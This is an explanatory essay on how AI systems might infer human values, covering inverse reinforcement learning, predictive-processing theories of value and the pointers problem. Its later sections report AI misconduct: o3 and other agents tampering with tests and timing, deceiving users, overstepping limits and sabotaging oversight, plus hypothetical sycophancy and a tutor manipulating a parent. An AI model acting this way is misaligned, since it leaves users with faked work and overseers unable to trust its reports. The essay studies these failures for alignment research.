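A change in the town would be more informative. If the bus and the path swapped destinations and she started walking, she had probably been taking the bus to get to the library. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that observing someone in sufficiently different environments lets an AI infer a reward that works in new ones, even if the observations still don't determine a unique reward.

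Without such observations, an AI can at least calculate how uncertain it should be. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses an agent's earlier behaviour to derive bounds on what it might do after a change. In the woman's case, the bounds would have to allow for both taking the bus and walking.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that recovering another player's exact reward can be impossible. Its goal is instead a reward that leads to approximately the same responses. That may be enough for playing against someone, but an AI redesigning the town's bus routes on the woman's behalf would need to know more.

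### Soup, pie and cake

So far we have taken for granted that the woman is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. (Armstrong is the researcher whose approach Worley was criticising.)

Imagine a canteen that offers two dishes each day. A man always chooses soup over pie, pie over cake, and soup over cake. At least three explanations fit:

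| Explanation | Reward for soup | Reward for pie | Reward for cake | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the dish with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the dish with the lower reward |
| No reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes soup if there is any, otherwise pie |

All three explanations predict every choice correctly. In the second, the man loves cake and always acts against his own wishes. In the third, he doesn't care what he eats and just follows a rule.

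Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ contains all the person's rationality and biases, and turns the reward function $R$ into behaviour. A pair fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person does. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

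New environments don't solve this problem, although they did for the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the anti-rational explanation would fit, because it reverses both what the man wants and what he does about it.

If the AI has to order lunch for the man, it should order soup under the first explanation, cake under the second, and anything at all under the third. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best possible one. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

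### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

The idea that the man always acts against his own wishes seems needlessly complicated, and scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation by this measure doesn't pick out the right one.

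The anti-rational explanation is hardly any longer than the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. Any realistic account of someone's wants and biases, however careful, also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that explains the same behaviour with all the wants reversed.

The no-reward explanation is also among the simplest. Running any correct explanation produces the man's behaviour, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The no-reward explanation is only slightly longer than this program, because all it adds is a statement that every reward is zero.

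Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to describe in detail how each choice falls short of what would be best for the person. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so their behaviour may not contain this information.

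One critic of the paper compared the problem to physics, where theories combine laws with initial conditions. A theory could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have no laws, yet physicists do find laws. A defender of the paper thought the two cases differed, and would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

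If people do have one, the critic may be right that it would give the shortest description of what they do. Even a slightly longer rival could then be much less probable. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. But whether a love of soup or a love of cake takes fewer digits to write may depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one can design a language in which a chosen explanation takes a single character.

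### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One example is "He usually picks what he likes", which is enough for someone to order the man soup instead of cake.

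Noisy rationality is a more precise version, but it treats every regular mistake as a preference. Suppose a woman who wants to stop smoking lights up 88 per cent of the time when she has a cigarette. An AI that assumes noisy rationality infers that smoking is 2 units of utility better for her than not smoking. If it instead assumed that people give too much weight to immediate rewards, it could explain the same behaviour by inferring that she wants to stop but finds the next cigarette hard to resist.

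Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount later rewards differently from how most methods assume. They think no model of human choice will ever be fully accurate, so they ask how inaccurate it can be before the inferred rewards go wrong, and derive exact conditions for several standard models. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which inaccurate models of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. But to improve the model of the smoker, researchers need to know which of her choices are mistakes, and this is partly what they wanted to learn from the model.

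An AI can also change the behaviour it is learning from, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how an AI that is uncertain about someone's values could gain by doing so. Suppose an AI tutor can teach a mother's son fractions, which is worth 10 to her. It can also persuade her to pursue gold stars, and it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she would then truly value them. The tutor can print enough stars to be worth 1,000 to her if she values them and nothing if she doesn't. Persuading her has an expected value of $0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 50$, which is more than the 10 from teaching fractions, so the tutor persuades her.

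One could describe the mother afterwards as a rational person who values gold stars, or as someone who values her son's understanding but whose behaviour the tutor has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in situations where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. They point out that there is no natural default situation for comparison, so by their definition a tutor that fails to correct the mother's existing mistakes is overriding her too.

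### Looking at how Alice decides

Worley hoped to avoid many of these problems by reading values from error signals in the brain, which he thought would require less inference. An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper supports part of this idea. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

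Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

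This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the brain has no such labels. In a discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

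Worley's theory offers part of such a function, since it identifies low prediction error with good and high prediction error with bad. If the theory is correct, an AI with a good enough scanner wouldn't need to guess how rational Alice was to find out how she felt. But a scanner can't show that the signal it measures is the one an AI should try to improve. Choosing that signal is also a normative assumption, though about brains instead of behaviour.

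### Why shouldn't heroin count?

Even if the theory is correct and the scanner works, an AI that tries to produce more of the good signal will soon discover that heroin produces it. A commenter on Worley's theory objected that people want things to happen in the world, and not just to have certain brain states. The AI would therefore have to learn under what normal conditions the signal is a good guide to what someone wants, and that being on heroin isn't one of them. The commenter thought that deciding this would involve value judgements, and that the AI might have to learn those from behaviour, which Worley was trying to avoid.

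The commenter also worried about opinions on more abstract questions that people care about, such as how they should make decisions, whether someone who has changed a great deal is still the same person, and how many people there should be. An AI that learned everything from behaviour would treat these opinions the same way as a liking for good food. If the AI took only the liking for food from a brain signal, it might give the opinions a different status, and the two might be incompatible. Even so, Worley's post had made the commenter more favourable to using a model of the brain, provided that the AI treated the model's results as indirect evidence.

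Worley agreed that crudely reducing values to valence would ignore much of what people care about, but replied that brains must compute all the concerns the commenter had raised. If brains work by minimising prediction error, a person's objection to heroin also expresses prediction error, so a theory grounded in the brain needn't leave it out.

Suppose an AI offers a woman heroin. The thought of it produces a signal of −5 in her brain, but the drug would produce a signal of +100. Worley is right that her objection is also in her brain. But an AI that adds up the signals will give her the drug, and one that follows her reaction to the offer won't. Both AIs have the same information about her brain, and it doesn't settle which rule they should use.

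We could tell the AI to follow people's reactions to what it proposes. This gives the right answer for the woman, but the wrong one for a man who is terrified of having a tooth out but would be very glad afterwards. It also fails for someone already addicted to heroin, who reacts to the offer of it with +50. The AI would have to distinguish the reactions that express what people value from those that don't. Worley could answer that brains compute this distinction too, when people think calmly about what they want. Someone would still have to decide that calm thought should override craving. So the reply shows that the relevant information is in the brain, but not how to pick it out without value judgements.

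The commenter replied, more practically, that the AI in question wouldn't minimise prediction error as people do. It would search and plan far better than any human, and the commenter asked how Worley would transfer human values into it. Worley had no method yet. He wanted a precise theory of values first because, without one, people could check a method only by watching what the AI did. The AI might behave well at first and then do something disastrous that people could have predicted with a better theory.

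In another exchange about Worley's ideas, a critic accepted that the brain plausibly computes a single valence that it uses to rate most decisions, but denied that this valence is what people mean by values. He argued that calling something an action requires the idea that the person could have done something else, which belongs to a description of people as agents and won't be found by looking at neurons. He thought preferences belong to the same level of description. He also thought that designers need a trustworthy process for learning values more than a correct theory of them. Worley answered that he didn't know how much theory such a process would require, so for safety he assumed it would require a complete one.

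### Balancing the humours

Even if an AI could identify which of someone's brain states were wishes, it would still have to work out what those wishes were about. John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly, which statisticians call latent variables. Someone who wants a friend to be happy, for example, wants more than a convincing smile. But "happy" is a variable in that person's own model of the world, and the AI's model may have no such variable. A variable may also correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy.

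The problem applies directly to predictive theories of value. If wants are predictions about the hidden states in a person's generative model, they have a clear meaning only within that model.

Take a mother in 1650 whose daughter has a bacterial infection. She believes that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, the humours, and she wants her daughter's humours to be in balance. An AI with modern medical knowledge wants to help her. Its model contains bacteria but no humours. It is considering three actions, one of which is to put rouge on the girl's cheeks while her mother is out:

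| Action | Mother's probability that the humours will balance | AI's probability that the girl will recover |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed the girl | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Give her an antibiotic | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Put rouge on her cheeks | 0.8, after seeing the girl | 0.6 |

If the AI asks the mother to rank treatments, she will choose bleeding. If it shows her pictures of how the girl might look tomorrow, it will learn to produce rosy cheeks. Wentworth gives a grimmer example, in which an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world low when its pictures include a news report of mass graves, but doesn't notice genocides that the pictures don't show. The AI may then conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

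The AI can't balance the humours either, because humours don't exist. Wentworth thinks this leaves an AI stuck, because its predictions may be badly wrong if it uses the person's model, and what the person wants may not be defined if it uses its own.

Most people today would give the girl the antibiotic, on the grounds that "balanced humours" meant something close to "health". This is probably right, but it requires translating from the mother's model to the AI's. Wentworth expects some variables to be translatable. Examining one tree helps us predict what other trees will be like, so any good model of the world is likely to represent trees. Health may be similar, since someone who is breathing easily this morning is likely to be able to eat this evening. Ghosts probably have no equivalent in a good model.

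We can't get the translation by watching what the mother does, because her actions depend only on her own estimates. We also can't learn from people's behaviour how much they value outcomes they can't affect. Wentworth, for example, cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, but his choices might never show this.

*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* connects the problem to what alignment researchers call an ontological crisis, in which an agent's new model of the world doesn't include the things it cared about. Demski, whose writing gave Wentworth the name "pointers problem", thought that nobody should impose a solution from outside, because the right way to translate old values into the new model depends partly on the person's own preferences. After learning about bacteria, the mother might say that she had only wanted her daughter to be well, while someone who saw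 the humours as part of a divine order might react differently.

### From one value to another

The mother's case is easier if she wants balanced humours only as a means to her daughter's recovery. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values are connected in this way, and that an AI can use the connections to infer some values from others. He proposes this formula for the value of an outcome $o$:

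$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. The impact is how much $o$ changes the expected value of another outcome $x_i$, according to the person's own model. Suppose the mother gives recovery a value of 10. She thinks her daughter has a 0.9 chance of recovering if the humours balance and a 0.2 chance if they don't. The balance then has a value of $9 - 2 = 7$ to her, although she doesn't value it for its own sake.

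An AI that understood this could ignore the humours and use its own probabilities of recovery. If the girl has a 0.95 chance of recovering with the antibiotic and a 0.6 chance without it, the antibiotic is worth $9.5 - 6 = 3.5$.

De Font-Reaulx is mainly interested in values that people never get a chance to act on. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would dislike finding one, because a scorpion threatens other things people value, such as their health. Spotify can predict which new songs someone will like from the habits of other listeners, but no such data exist for an unprecedented catastrophe. An AI could still infer that people would want to avoid it, because it would destroy so much else they care about.

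He criticises inverse reinforcement learning for confusing reward with value. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a program may infer that vaccination is rewarding in itself. This is the same mistake as thinking that the library visitor loves buses, and it would stop the program from inferring that Miriam wants to avoid the flu.

The proposal works well in the scorpion case, where nearly everyone has the same reasons. But Miriam may have got the vaccine because her employer required it, or to protect her elderly father, and the connections alone don't reveal which. An AI that assumed the wrong reason would make mistakes about her other values too. The connections also depend on beliefs that may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone to smoke if the person values smoking only because they think it is nearly harmless. He leaves the question open, and the case of the mother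 who wants her daughter bled raises the same question.

### Learning someone's concepts first

An AI can't use a person's model of the world unless it knows what is in that model. Rane and colleagues argue that AI systems should therefore learn people's concepts together with their values. They describe a woman who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

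Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Large blocks stood in the way, and some had "notches" that people could walk through. In one scenario, a simulated walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid. Without using the notches, it could reach pink in only one of three mazes, so it went to pink once and yellow twice.

A simplified calculation shows why it helps to infer concepts and rewards together. Suppose walkers choose their preferred goal nine times out of ten when they think they can reach both, and that all four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely at first.

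| Preferred goal | Uses notches? | Probability of going to pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Pink | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Yellow | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A program that assumes everyone uses the notches compares only the first two rows and gives a 90 per cent probability that the walker prefers yellow. A program that compares all four rows gives a probability of about 83 per cent that the walker prefers pink. Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where the program that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong.

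They also derive a limit on how much worse an AI can do by ignoring the person's own view of the task. The limit is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so it rises steeply as later rewards matter more. This quantity is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A mistake about what someone knows could therefore be much more serious when an AI plans their career than when it chooses their lunch.

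The same mistake can occur in studies of real journeys. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if the data omit something relevant, the learned reward may include the effects of people's beliefs or the constraints they face. If a lorry driver always avoids a bridge because of its weight limit, and the data omit weight limits, the driver will seem to dislike the bridge.

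Rane and colleagues then gave 100 people the same task as their programs. In the difficult scenario, 70 per cent correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with the program that inferred both concepts and rewards (0.97) than with the one that inferred only rewards (0.76), although four scenarios are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. Still, the result suggests that people consider what others know when they judge what others want.

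However, participants learned from the instructions that each walker would always pick the preferred colour if that goal seemed accessible, so they didn't have to work out whether the walkers were rational. Without this information, they could not have ruled out that a walker who went to pink whenever both goals seemed accessible preferred yellow and always went the wrong way.

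## Would an AI built or trained to predict share human values?

An AI that studies people from outside has to guess what they want, whereas children come to care about many things by growing up among people who already care about them. If the predictive account of human motivation is right, children do this with brains that reduce prediction error, and a machine that worked the same way might pick up the same values without anyone writing them down.

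William Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argued for something like this. He was worried that some developers would ignore any policy of building only AI with human values, so he wanted a reason to expect such values even from an AI whose makers hadn't tried to supply them. Beren Millidge, who replied to him in 2022, breaks the argument into five steps:

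1. A predictive processing agent learns and acts by minimising prediction error.
2. The human behaviour it would learn from has been mostly moral, and shows no one taking over the world.
3. An agent that learned from this behaviour wouldn't try to take over the world either.
4. A superintelligent AI of this kind would therefore probably be safe.
5. The first superintelligent AI will probably be of this kind, because brains seem to work this way and copying them may be the easiest route.

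Ratoff claims more than the third step. He thinks such an AI would come to value humanity as an end and to avoid doing harm, whatever motivations it started with. An AI could behave well without valuing humanity this way, for example to avoid being caught misbehaving.

The argument also requires the agent to treat the record of human conduct as evidence about what it will do itself. Someone who has watched herons for years can predict that a heron will stand still in shallow water, but she doesn't conclude that she will do the same. A child has some reason to draw conclusions about herself from the people around her, since she is the same sort of creature. A machine in a data centre could predict that people keep their promises without concluding anything about whether it will keep its own.

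Engineers can link prediction to action by training a machine on human actions as if they were its own, then having it act out its predictions. Millidge has this kind of agent in mind, and he accepts most of the argument about it. It would act like an average person. It might notice a way to take over the world, but it would be very unlikely to try, because people hardly ever do. He objects that nobody would bother to build it, because there are already plenty of average people and the point of a superintelligence is to do useful things that people can't.

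Millidge also rejects Ratoff's view of goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Ratoff offers predictive processing as an alternative to this Humean separation of goals from intelligence, but Millidge considers it an example of the thesis, since minimising sensory prediction error is one of many objectives a designer could choose. If the designer instead defines error as the difference between the actual world and a desired state, the same architecture will pursue whatever state the designer specifies. For example, an AI whose desired state was one company owning every port in the world would start buying ports. Engineers already build predictive controllers like this, with the desired state as a prior.

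### Predicting the next word

Language models are the nearest thing to Ratoff's agent that engineers have built on a large scale. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to lower

$$L = -\sum_t \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. This is the surprise of each token, as in the dark room example, added up over the text. To write something, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. So the link between watching and acting comes built in: what the model writes is its prediction of what would come next.

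Such a model predicts the particular text in front of it, so calling it "average" is misleading. After the opening of a careful legal opinion, the most likely continuation is more careful legal reasoning, and the model may produce a page in a minute that would take a lawyer a week. A pure predictor could therefore be much more useful than an average person, at least up to the level of the people whose writing it learned from.

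But its safety depends on the text in the same way. After the first three messages of a romance scam, the most likely next message asks for money. Reproducing human behaviour is a problem even if that behaviour is good on average. Suppose 95 per cent of people who find a wallet hand it in. A model that reproduced this frequency would keep one wallet in twenty, so if a million copies each found a wallet, they would keep about 50,000.

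The AI systems that now do expert work can't show whether a pure predictor would be useless, because they aren't pure predictors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model of that name, claims the best results so far in professional work and several other fields, and credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), they did significantly worse when a task needed strategic judgement or a good model of an adversary. One would expect this pattern if much of their skill came from training on results that a computer can check, and not from text alone. Millidge seems to have been right that developers would want more than imitation, and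 they got it by adding a target.

### What reinforcement adds

In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers often limit how far the model can move from where it started. In the ideal case of one common method, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

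Here $R(y)$ is the score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. The symbol $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to add up to one.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten tests, but the task is too hard for it. It could write an honest program that passes three of them, admit that it can't do the task, or tamper with the tests so that they all report a pass. People rarely tamper with tests, so after pre-training the probability that the model does so is only 1 per cent.

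| Answer | Score | After pre-training | Light reinforcement (β = 1) | Heavy reinforcement (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0.3 | 70% | 75% | 6% |
| Admission of failure | 0 | 29% | 23% | 0.1% |
| Tampering | 1 | 1% | 2% | 94% |

The old probabilities reflect what people write, and the scores reflect what the tests reward. The user's wishes affect the formula only to the extent that the probabilities or the scores reflect them. With light reinforcement, the model's behavior still depends mostly on human habits, but with heavy reinforcement it depends mostly on the scores. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introduction to alignment, suggests that current language models are mostly nice partly because they start from human reasoning, and that this may matter less as reinforcement continues.

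Training on people's scores can also teach an AI the wrong thing. The same introduction imagines a chatbot with a critic, a part that learns to predict reward from the chatbot's internal thoughts and so determines which answers the chatbot prefers. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, has an opinion on each, and is right about 90. If the user rewards answers that seem true to them, an honest chatbot gets 90 rewards and one that repeats the user's opinions gets 100. The two policies are about equally simple, because the critic can compare an answer with what the chatbot believes or with what the chatbot thinks the user believes, so training tends to favor the policy that earns more reward, which is repeating the user's opinions.

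Unlike a language model, this critic starts from scratch, so the example may overstate the danger for current systems. But the critic is a predictor in the strictest sense, and it predicts reward better by assigning value to the wrong thing.

### Knowing and caring

Long before language models, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building more powerful machines that value that happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence built this way would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a recogniser good enough for the job wouldn't mistake those for happy people.

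Language models have made Hibbard's reply look better, since they can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. One participant in an online discussion about how much this matters thought it had removed a real obstacle, because until deep learning it was far from obvious that an AI could learn an accurate model of complex human values before it became dangerous.

A second participant thought this had nothing to do with alignment. They wrote that the problem was never learning human values but "that the AI won't care about human values". On this view, a superintelligent AI would understand what people value as it understands chemistry, without being moved by it. Human fraud makes this easy to believe, since a man who preys on widows has to know what they hope for in order to rob them. Quintin Pope observed that learning to predict doesn't make anyone value prediction. Similarly,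 learning to predict what people value needn't make anyone share those values.

The optimists' best case came from a participant who quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". On that view, an AI would fail to care about goodness because its designers couldn't show it what goodness was. The participant argued that "if it turns out that you can teach goodness from labeled data", people face a different strategic situation, although they didn't think this made alignment easy. An AI that chooses the plan it rates highest needs a way to recognise a good plan, and a model that has learned what people mean by "good" might provide one, so the argument doesn't assume that knowing what is good makes an AI care about it.

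The second participant conceded that the 2008 passage was decent evidence, then raised the issue of timing. The designers have to point the AI at goodness while they can still change its goals. This participant doubted that an AI would understand goodness well enough by then, because people's values change when they reflect on them and even a very clever person can't say exactly what those values are. That doubt is partly about knowledge, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem. It also raises the pointers problem again, since a concept of goodness that works on familiar examples may not settle unfamiliar ones.

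Yudkowsky had made the related point that an AI built to predict people will naturally group together the things they approve of, which include bribes and successful deceptions as well as kind acts. This is less troubling for a model trained on huge amounts of text, because the text is full of people condemning bribery and the model can tell a bribe from a present. The remaining question is whether this distinction affects what the system does.

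### When the model can say what the user wanted

The best evidence on this question comes from reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the set-up, without doing the task. Older examples looked like the result of ignorance. An AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it couldn't have known what its designers intended.

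METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) looks at whether ignorance also explains the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out. It also disabled part of the timing, so that it seemed to take almost no time. When the evaluators asked ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time.

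That answer came after the cheating, so it doesn't prove that the user's intention played any part in o3's reasoning while it was writing the program. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports earlier evidence from reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it acts. In these traces, models acknowledge the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate options and then break the rules. A model that had hacked once also nearly always did it again in the same run, which suggests that the hacks weren't accidents.

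METR also tried giving o3 clearer instructions on another task, adding four different messages to the prompt and running each version 20 times. Asking it to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR expects that o3 could tell the story was contrived, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. But it's hard to explain these runs by a lack of information about what the user wanted.

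Other cases do look like failures of knowledge. On some tasks, o3 reliably judged that its hacks matched the user's intentions. In one programming task, it often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. In another, the models METR tested used forbidden operations, possibly because they had forgotten the instruction. METR also found hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring function.

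People who did METR's tasks had a financial reason to get high scores, but METR knew of only one who had hacked in a similar way, though a few found easier methods, such as starting their clock late. A model that only predicted what people do in this situation would therefore rarely hack. METR suggests that o3 learned the habit from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever gets a high reward. The results show that training on scores can override what a model learned by imitation. They don't count against Ratoff's claim that a pure imitator of people would behave much as people do.

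*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, supports this by comparing two versions of a smaller model, o3-mini, during reinforcement learning. In the version that learned to hack its rewards, two other kinds of misconduct, tool deception and oversight sabotage, also increased, while both decreased in the baseline version. The two versions probably didn't come to differ much in what they knew about people's wishes, so the difference in reward is the better explanation.

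Two studies of stated values are harder to interpret. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values six language models said they held with the actions they favoured, across many cultures and social topics, and found that the two matched poorly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about what to do and then wrote dialogue. Even after this reasoning, the dialogue often departed from the stated values, and checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. But people also fail to act on the values they profess, and psychologists studied this gap in people before anyone tested machines for it. A good predictor of human text would reproduce the gap even if it had no aim of its own that conflicted with its statements.

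Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or seem to have finished it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which summarises the findings, reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating.

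In one incident, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and then deliberately widened its confidence interval to make its result look more plausible. The deception depended on predicting what a human reader would find suspicious, so an agent with a poorer understanding of people would have deceived less effectively.

METR gathered these incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests, so the list is weak evidence of how common they are. The companies could also withdraw before approving the release of their information, or have some of it removed. METR knows of no agent that took egregious actions outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power. The agents' aims seem to have been mostly narrow and close to what their training rewarded.

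Cheating can even make a model's capability hard to measure. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account, but METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

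OpenAI reports that its later model Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. If so, problems with a model's aims don't simply grow with its ability, and more training can reduce them. But this is the company's own evaluation, and METR's report on Sol had warned that a model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. Counting violations can't show whether a model has lost the tendency to cheat or now cheats only where nobody looks, just as a man's lunches couldn't show whether he loved soup or loved cake and always chose badly.

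### Giving an agent someone else's preferences

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) accepts that reinforcement from human feedback constrains behaviour, but doubts that it produces motivation like ours. It places models that only seem aligned in an "agential uncanny valley", where treating them as agents with beliefs and desires doesn't reliably predict what they will do. Some active inference researchers want to build human-like motivation differently.

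Jan Kulveit compares language models with active inference agents in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. During pre-training, a language model receives tokens much as a brain receives sensations, but it can't act to change them. After its release, its words change the world because people act on them and post them online. When a person acts, they perceive the effects almost at once, as when they move a hand and what they see changes. For the language models Kulveit was discussing, the loop from action back to perception and learning was slow or missing. Agents that run their own code and read the results now have a fast loop from action to perception within a task, but the results don't normally change the model itself until further training.

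Closing the loop wouldn't give such a system human wants. Kulveit thinks that an active inference system would by default explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. People also have targets fixed by evolution, such as body temperature, and they learn other predictions that help them meet those targets. Someone who has learned to wear a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside expects to have one on, so they pick one up on the way out. A language model can learn about sweaters from text, but it has no body temperature to maintain.

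Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose that an AI should get its target from other agents. It would learn a model of the world that included people and their models of the world. They hold that in active inference a person's model supplies their preferences, so learning the model would tell the AI what the person wants. They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's model gives to their current data, which is how Friston, a co-author, had earlier defined value. Harm is the negative of well-being. They count an AI as aligned with someone to the extent that its actions are probable under that person's model. Because expected free energy rewards resolving ambiguity, the AI would ask questions when it was unsure.

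Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being turned down for promotion and 0.1 to getting it. By this definition, her well-being would be about −0.1 if she were turned down and −2.3 if she were promoted, so a robot designed to minimise harm would try to get her turned down. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes a similar problem, in which a person expects failure and brings it about, but here the robot would help to cause the failure. Da Costa and colleagues could answer that her model is meant to describe how things should go from her point of view. But then the AI has to work out which of her expectations are also her preferences, and the definition doesn't help with that.

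They go on to sketch Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The robot scores each action $a$ by its expected free energy, with the person's harm $h$ as the only outside variable it cares about:

$$G = D_{KL}\big[P(h \mid a, d)\,\|\,P(h \mid d)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(o \mid h, d)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the robot's own data, and $P(h \mid d)$ is its preferred distribution, which its designers would weight heavily towards low harm. The ambiguity term leads the robot to seek observations that reveal how the person is doing.

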